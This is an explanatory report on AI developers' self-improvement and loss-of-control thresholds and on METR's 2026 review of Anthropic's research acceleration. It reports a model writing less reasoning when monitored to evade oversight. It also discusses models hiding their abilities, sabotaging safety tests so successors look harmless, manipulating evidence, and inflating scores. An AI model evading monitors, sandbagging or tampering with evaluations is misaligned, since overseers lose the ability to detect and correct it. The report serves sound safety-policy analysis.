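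GPT-6 Astra shows some of what tier 2 describes. When researchers told it to attack a decoy target, it wrote much less reasoning if it knew that a monitor was reading, and in some successful attacks at the highest effort settings it wrote none. But OpenAI reports that a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. Evading only one kind of monitor falls short of reliable evasion across many methods.

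Tier 3 would be difficult to establish by testing, because a developer normally learns what a model can do by watching it, and a model reaches tier 3 when watching it is no longer enough to tell. If the developer's monitors failed a series of deliberate trials, as some of OpenAI's did with GPT-6 Astra, it could infer that the model was near tier 3. Without such trials, a tier 3 model that concealed its abilities would look like a tier 1 model.

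These tiers bear more on unstoppability than the self-improvement threshold does because they combine ability with evasion, and people cannot stop something they have not noticed. But if people can no longer monitor a model, they might still be able to stop it by switching off every machine it runs on, and the tiers do not distinguish a model that evades its monitors inside one data centre from one that has already spread.

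### Google DeepMind's research thresholds

Google DeepMind removed its autonomy level in February 2025, two months before OpenAI made its change. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework kept two levels for machine-learning research. A model reached the first if people could use it, or had used it, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reached the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost.

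The automation level is more concrete than OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" because it specifies whom the model must replace and at what cost. It is also lower in one respect, since a model can replace a team without surpassing it. Google DeepMind could test whether a model has reached this level by giving it a real team's work for a few months, but a full check would require doing this for every such team.

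Some of the concern behind the autonomy level moved to new levels for "instrumental reasoning". These apply when a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Like OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, they concern whether the developer can still supervise the model. Nothing in the new version directly replaced the old autonomy level, which covered what a model could do once it was beyond supervision.

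A third version, in September 2025, kept levels for acceleration and for automation. Google DeepMind had previously promised to review a model's safety case before release if the model had reached a critical level. It now extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. This closes a gap in the oversight of automated research, because a company can use a model to speed up its own work for months without releasing it.

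In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below both research levels. Part of the evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which METR had timed human experts. The problems take people about a day, so a low score can help rule out that a model could automate a team's work, but a high score would not show that it could do what a team does in a year. The result is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about Google's newest models.

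## Anthropic's threshold: AI that doubles the rate of AI progress

Anthropic's framework also moved from replication to AI research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has had nine versions since September 2023, and six of them introduced or changed a threshold for autonomy or AI research. The latest, version 3.4, was still in force in mid-November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators that month that it had met the current threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

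| Version | What meets the threshold | What meeting it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A model succeeds half the time on a set of replication tasks | Security against criminals and other non-state thieves, stricter rules for deployment, and a pause if these are not ready |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job, or AI progress doubles | At least the same security, and probably a written case about misaligned models |
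| 2.1 (March 2025), lower level | A model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job | The same security and the written case |
| 2.1 (March 2025), higher level | AI progress doubles | At least security against theft by states, and probably the written case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of progress into one | Security research, monitoring of AI development, and public reports |
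| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models can replace all research staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest earlier rate | As in 3.0 |

### How research replaced replication

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a set of dangerous abilities to the safeguards they required. A model reached ASL-3, one level above the models of the time, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate. For replication, Anthropic set the threshold at a 50 per cent success rate across tasks it had developed with advice from METR. A model met this threshold even if it needed extra training or better tools to do so, as long as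 these cost less than 1 per cent of what its original training had cost.

The tasks assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, and Anthropic pointed out that this significantly limited the risk. In the earlier calculation of copies added and removed, the threshold concerned only *a*, the rate at which copies appear.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it had since concluded that models at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. A model now reached the checkpoint if it could complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but it no longer had to apply them automatically.

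The checkpoint was partly meant to warn of models that could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". This description is close to the unstoppability clause. The 2026 rewrite dropped the checkpoint, and none of the four thresholds in the current policy concerns replication.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also reports that some of its first-year tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

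The October 2024 version introduced the first threshold for AI research, because faster research could produce new abilities more quickly than Anthropic could evaluate them. A model able to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher would meet the threshold, and so would a doubling in the rate of progress. In March 2025 Anthropic made these separate levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, with different safeguards for each.

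Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that split. For AI R&D-4, it required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which Anthropic would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. For AI R&D-5, it required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

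Version 2.2 also narrowed ASL-3 security so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which they could do without anyone stealing weights.

### The level that became hard to rule out

Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

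On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

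Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-4 would probably have changed little inside Anthropic. The sabotage report already covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered, and the company had been applying ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. The declaration would have mattered more outside the company, as a public statement that a model could do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy, which eliminated the AI R&D-4 level.

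Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the higher level, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that the definition could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI improves or that it doubles how much researchers get done.

Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and added the replacement of the company's research staff as an alternative. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. This comparison excludes acceleration from other causes, such as greater investment in chips, but Anthropic has to estimate the new baseline because it cannot be observed.

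### The current test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If those employees cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do all their work for five billion would count. Few companies would replace their staff at that price, but the cost of running a model with a given ability tends to fall, so the allowance provides some warning before replacement becomes economical.

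The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
- the automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity;
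- if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met before the acceleration shows up in its data. The test can therefore work as a leading indicator, whereas OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold acceleration to have already lasted several months. But outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a measurement.

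### Why doubling turns 9 into 81

In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they multiply effective compute, a measure that counts both kinds of improvement, by nine:

3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two normal years. Each normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, so the result is:

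9 × 9 = 81

In other words, effective compute normally triples every six months, and at the doubled rate it triples every three.

The 2024 policy applied the same method to estimates of real progress. From 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplying the three gives about 35. Squaring 35 gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

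Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds if AI speeds up only part of the process. Suppose that chips take as long as ever to make and install, so computing power still grows threefold a year. Algorithms must then supply the rest of the 81-fold gain:

81 ÷ 3 = 27

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they take three years to become 27 times as efficient. For overall progress to double, they must therefore make that gain in one year instead of three, which means algorithmic progress must triple.

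Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic notes that, in general, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, in which researchers work for five weeks and then wait five more for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers twice as fast, the project takes seven and a half weeks, and the company completes only a third more projects a year. Even if AI did the researchers' part instantly, the number of projects would only double. A company whose staff honestly report getting twice as much done could therefore be well short of the threshold.

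### Fast progress that does not speed up

The July 2026 revision dealt with a case in which AI contributes a great deal but progress does not accelerate. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year before AI helped with research. Without AI, growth would now have slowed to threefold a year, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Ninefold growth equals two successive threefold increases, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which is the doubling that version 3.1 required. This case does not count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than it was before AI helped.

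Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might continue at the same pace if the slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out AI's contribution. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which the company concedes has been hard to define in practice. Version 3.1 required only that continued progress "could" lead to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely.

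The change makes sense if the concern is how much time people have to prepare. If the pace of progress holds steady, safety researchers have as long as before to study each new generation of models. If the pace doubles, a safeguard that takes a year to build is ready only after two years' worth of progress at the old pace. But in the example, AI already accounts for half of the progress, so the company depends on systems it may not fully understand. If the other causes of the slowdown then disappeared, the pace could double with little warning.

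Like OpenAI's research threshold, this one is mostly relevant to the impact clause. Anthropic worries that faster AI research could make all the other dangers it tracks develop very quickly. The threshold's full title is "Automated R&D in key domains", and its examples include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. That range resembles Critch and Krueger's technological autonomy much more closely than AI research alone does. But for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

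### Sabotage that nobody can undo

The 2026 rewrite also added a threshold for sabotage, which Anthropic first called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and now calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold applies even if the systems have no such aim, as long as they could carry out the sabotage if directed to, whether by a person or accidentally by training.

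Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mostly inside AI companies in the near term, where models could interfere with how developers train and deploy successor models, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Later, it may also apply to systems that governments use.

This threshold is closer to the unstoppability clause than the research threshold is, but it requires only that the increase in risk be irreversible. For example, a model might alter the results of a safety test so that a dangerous successor appears harmless. The world would not yet have changed, and if people discovered the tampering in time, they could repeat the test and refuse to deploy the successor. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. If nobody noticed the tampering, the result could be the unrecognised prepotence that Critch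 and Krueger describe.

Whether a model meets the threshold also depends on how people use it. The same model could meet it at a company whose AI agents write most of the training code, but not at one that uses the model to answer customers' questions. Prepotence also depends on the people around a system, and few other tests take them into account.

Once its systems meet the sabotage threshold, Anthropic must describe their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers could argue mainly that their systems are incapable of it. As the systems improve, developers would have to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence that the systems are not inclined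 to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

### What crossing the research threshold requires

Once Anthropic has crossed the research threshold, its plan is to:

- complete "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems;
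- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings and by trying to defeat its own auditing methods;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them;
- report publicly on all this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed the bug bounty goal in October, almost three months early. That goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so completing it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could control AI systems that do its research.

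None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. The if-then commitment still has the same condition, but meeting it now leads mostly to research, monitoring and disclosure. The monitoring could still help people stop a system by making them more likely to notice if it was sabotaging their work.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are far more demanding. At this threshold, it thinks a frontier developer should make a strong argument for three claims:

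- nobody outside the company, including teams backed by the most powerful states, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights;
- malicious insiders, including the chief executive, do not gain significant help in causing one;
- its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously.

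The last claim would be especially hard to support. By then, AI systems might have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be good at deception. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. It does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

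Neither promise seems likely to take effect soon. OpenAI has released a model that it rates High for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly be sure of a large lead. OpenAI has also admitted that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, so it is unlikely that every competitor will have strong arguments. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause outside these two situations, but it does not promise one.

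The term "highly capable" causes another difficulty because it applies to a single model that crosses the research threshold, whereas acceleration is a trend across models. According to Zinner, the day before Anthropic told regulators it had met the threshold, it reported that its newest released model probably had not. The policy automatically requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to assess the risk. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, asks for one. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that triggers automatic review.

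### The dispute over rewriting the thresholds

Critics complain that Anthropic loosened its thresholds as its models approached them, and the dates partly support them. Anthropic abolished AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule it out. It narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025, it abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

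The consequences of reaching the threshold changed most. In 2025, doubling the rate of progress would have required at least security against theft by states, which the current policy only recommends to the industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case or implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. They are particularly concerned about the pause, mainly because dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They also argue that stopping work would send a far stronger signal than publishing a worrying report and carrying on.

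Other changes made the policy stricter or more open, such as a new sabotage threshold and Risk Reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. They first reacted rather negatively, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not keep.

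Anthropic gave its reasons in a blog post that is also called *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had found thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, and uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report had concluded that its highest security level was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

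The company mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote about not wanting to tie the company to the mast.

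In 2023 Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that catastrophic risks from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose them. The next year it added a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was therefore conditional before 2026, although many people had understood it as binding.

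The argument is correct that one company cannot keep the total risk low, but one company can still reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a system. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9 per cent. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the other two developers' chances to more than about 3 per cent each, for example because they no longer benefited from the first developer's safety research. Anthropic gives reasons to expect some effect of this kind but does not estimate its size.

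Another argument for the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund include this among the company's justifications and credit Karnofsky, who wrote the account of if-then commitments described earlier, with leading the rewrite. This incentive is a good reason to make declaring a crossing less burdensome and also to let someone else decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but under the current policy Anthropic still makes that decision itself.

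## Measuring the speed-up: METR at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of the evidence on whether the company had met its research threshold. On 5 November METR published its conclusions that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold.

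### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, and data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. METR also saw staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. It interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld other information in a few cases.

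*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had produced, although it could look at sample tasks and answers. If a model had inflated its scores by cheating, METR would have had to notice this in the records or hear about it from staff.

The unreleased models made a large difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, between July and October. METR could place such models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. The newer models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible. The released models alone could also fit a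 single jump with the Mythos generation, followed by progress at the old pace. The newer models are also why METR's estimate of the acceleration, 1.9 times, is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to point out where they depended on redacted material. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its text. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine this evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would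 have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other developers would learn from them how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This is a good reason to hide the methods behind the speed-up. Zinner also lists forecasts of how future models will perform among the redacted material. The argument is weaker for these, because competitors would learn much less from a forecast about how to match that performance.

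METR has some independence from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depends on those companies for access to their models and data.

### The index behind the 1.9

METR's main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, of which OpenAI also has an internal version. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can put models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. The method estimates an ability, *θ*, for each model and a difficulty, *b*, for each test. In the simplest version, a model's chance of success is:

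1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and if two units higher, 88 per cent.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, few results connect the public and internal data, so the scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes. This matters less for METR, which was comparing Anthropic with its own past.

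In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). OpenAI's threshold for its highest level of self-improvement is five times the 2024 rate of progress, so Anthropic's acceleration would fall far short of it.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

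An assumption about difficulty can matter this much because the index has no natural unit. Suppose that a company's score rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, so progress appears 1.9 times as fast. The second gain comes from harder tasks. If those tasks are really 40 per cent closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the same results amount to a gain of 11.4 points and a speed-up of about 1.1 times. If they are 50 per cent further apart, the same results amount to a gain of 28.5 points and a speed-up of almost 2.9 times.

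A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar objection by comparing the index to IQ. A 15-point rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The objection means that nobody can establish a precise doubling from the index alone, though it does not show that the acceleration is an illusion.

The choice of baseline creates another difficulty. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. If the earlier rate was 20 per cent below normal, for example, progress at 1.9 times that rate would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate:

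1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52

The index is also skewed towards tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes what people can do in practice.

METR took all this into account in its overall estimate, along with non-public evidence. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and some of the team disagreed with the estimate. METR had expected much less acceleration, partly because research tends to yield diminishing returns.

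The ninefold example from the previous section gives an idea of scale. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, then progress at 1.9 times the normal rate gives:

9^1.9 ≈ 65

A full doubling gives 81, so a rate 5 per cent below the threshold lowers the year's total by about 20 per cent. At METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3, the totals would be about 17 and 729. These numbers are only illustrative, because the index measures test performance, not effective compute.

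### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Progress has accelerated before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. A doubling in 2026 could likewise have come from a new training method, more staff or more chips.

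After checking Anthropic's records of training compute, METR was confident in ruling out one of these explanations, a faster increase in that compute. Anthropic was using more and more computing power, but to cause an acceleration, computing power has to grow faster than before. If it triples every year and models improve steadily as a result, another year of tripling brings another year of steady improvement.

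The ninefold example shows how large the change would have had to be. There, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. For computing power alone to raise the total from 9 to 65, it would have had to grow nearly 22-fold:

65 ÷ 3 ≈ 22

The real figures will differ, but a change that large would be hard to miss in the records. METR's conclusion does not rule out that the computing power researchers use for experiments is part of the explanation.

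METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

The 80 per cent applies to the acceleration and not to all of Anthropic's progress. The index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the extra is 0.9, and AI's share of it is:

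0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

AI alone would therefore have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. (The match between the 1.7 and the figure for Haiku 5.5 is a coincidence.) AI accounted for 0.72 of a total of 1.9, or 38 per cent of Anthropic's progress.

People were still directing the research. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that its fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to a Reuters report on CNA, METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

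### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October 2026, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR gave the results very little weight, partly because people had put so little effort into their answers.

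People can also be sincerely wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the finding that the developers thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20 per cent, when it had actually increased it by 19 per cent. The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so it does not show that AI slows Anthropic's researchers down.

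Large productivity claims also imply more than people may intend. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described one literal reading, in which AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would mean 96 hours of work from each technical employee's eight-hour day.

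Even if the twelvefold figure were correct, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. In the earlier example of a ten-week project, researchers spend half the time waiting for experiments. If AI makes them 12 times as fast, their five weeks of work take about three days, and the whole project takes 5.4 weeks. The company then completes 1.85 times as many projects in the same period. The numbers are invented, so the result's closeness to METR's estimate is a coincidence, but the example shows how a large gain for individuals can lead to only a modest one for the company.

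One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If researchers used to choose the most promising ideas, the additional experiments will be less valuable on average than the ones they were already running, so a researcher could run 12 times as many experiments without learning 12 times as much.

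### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

METR had begun checking Anthropic's claims about automated research months earlier. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded mainly by information that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field.

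Much of the February argument depended on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the report relied heavily on internal evidence the public could not see.

METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR was right to worry about this, because Anthropic's models were still far from replacing its researchers when the company declared the threshold met that November.

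By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes. Its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic stated in the public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

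A private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private report that it was plausible the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

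"Less than two" was accurate, but it implied more precision than anyone had, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic's statements changed quickly that autumn, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors about its business and risks.

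| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
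| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, while the filing was about the pace of progress across successive models, including ones Anthropic expected to build.

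The word "expected" did a lot of work in the determination. METR's estimates allow a rough check on whether progress was already twice what Anthropic would have achieved without AI's help, which is one of the policy's conditions. If the other causes alone had raised the rate to 1.18 times its earlier level, then AI was making Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been:

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

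That is short of a doubling. If AI continued to cause 80 per cent of the acceleration, the total rate would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier level before AI's contribution doubled it. This calculation is this report's own and treats two very uncertain estimates as exact, so it cannot show that Anthropic was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

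Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic did not tell regulators which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

Anthropic's share sale may also have made the declaration easier. On 10 November the company was offering shares worth up to 64.4 billion dollars, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company can face legal trouble if it leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so it has an incentive to disclose such risks. Anthropic's earlier safety policy had given it the opposite incentive. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

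### What Anthropic did next

Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to the research, monitoring and reporting described earlier, but not to slowing down. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that more reports would follow. McCandlish had already promised one on 5 November that would contain Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress, its position under the policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

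On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

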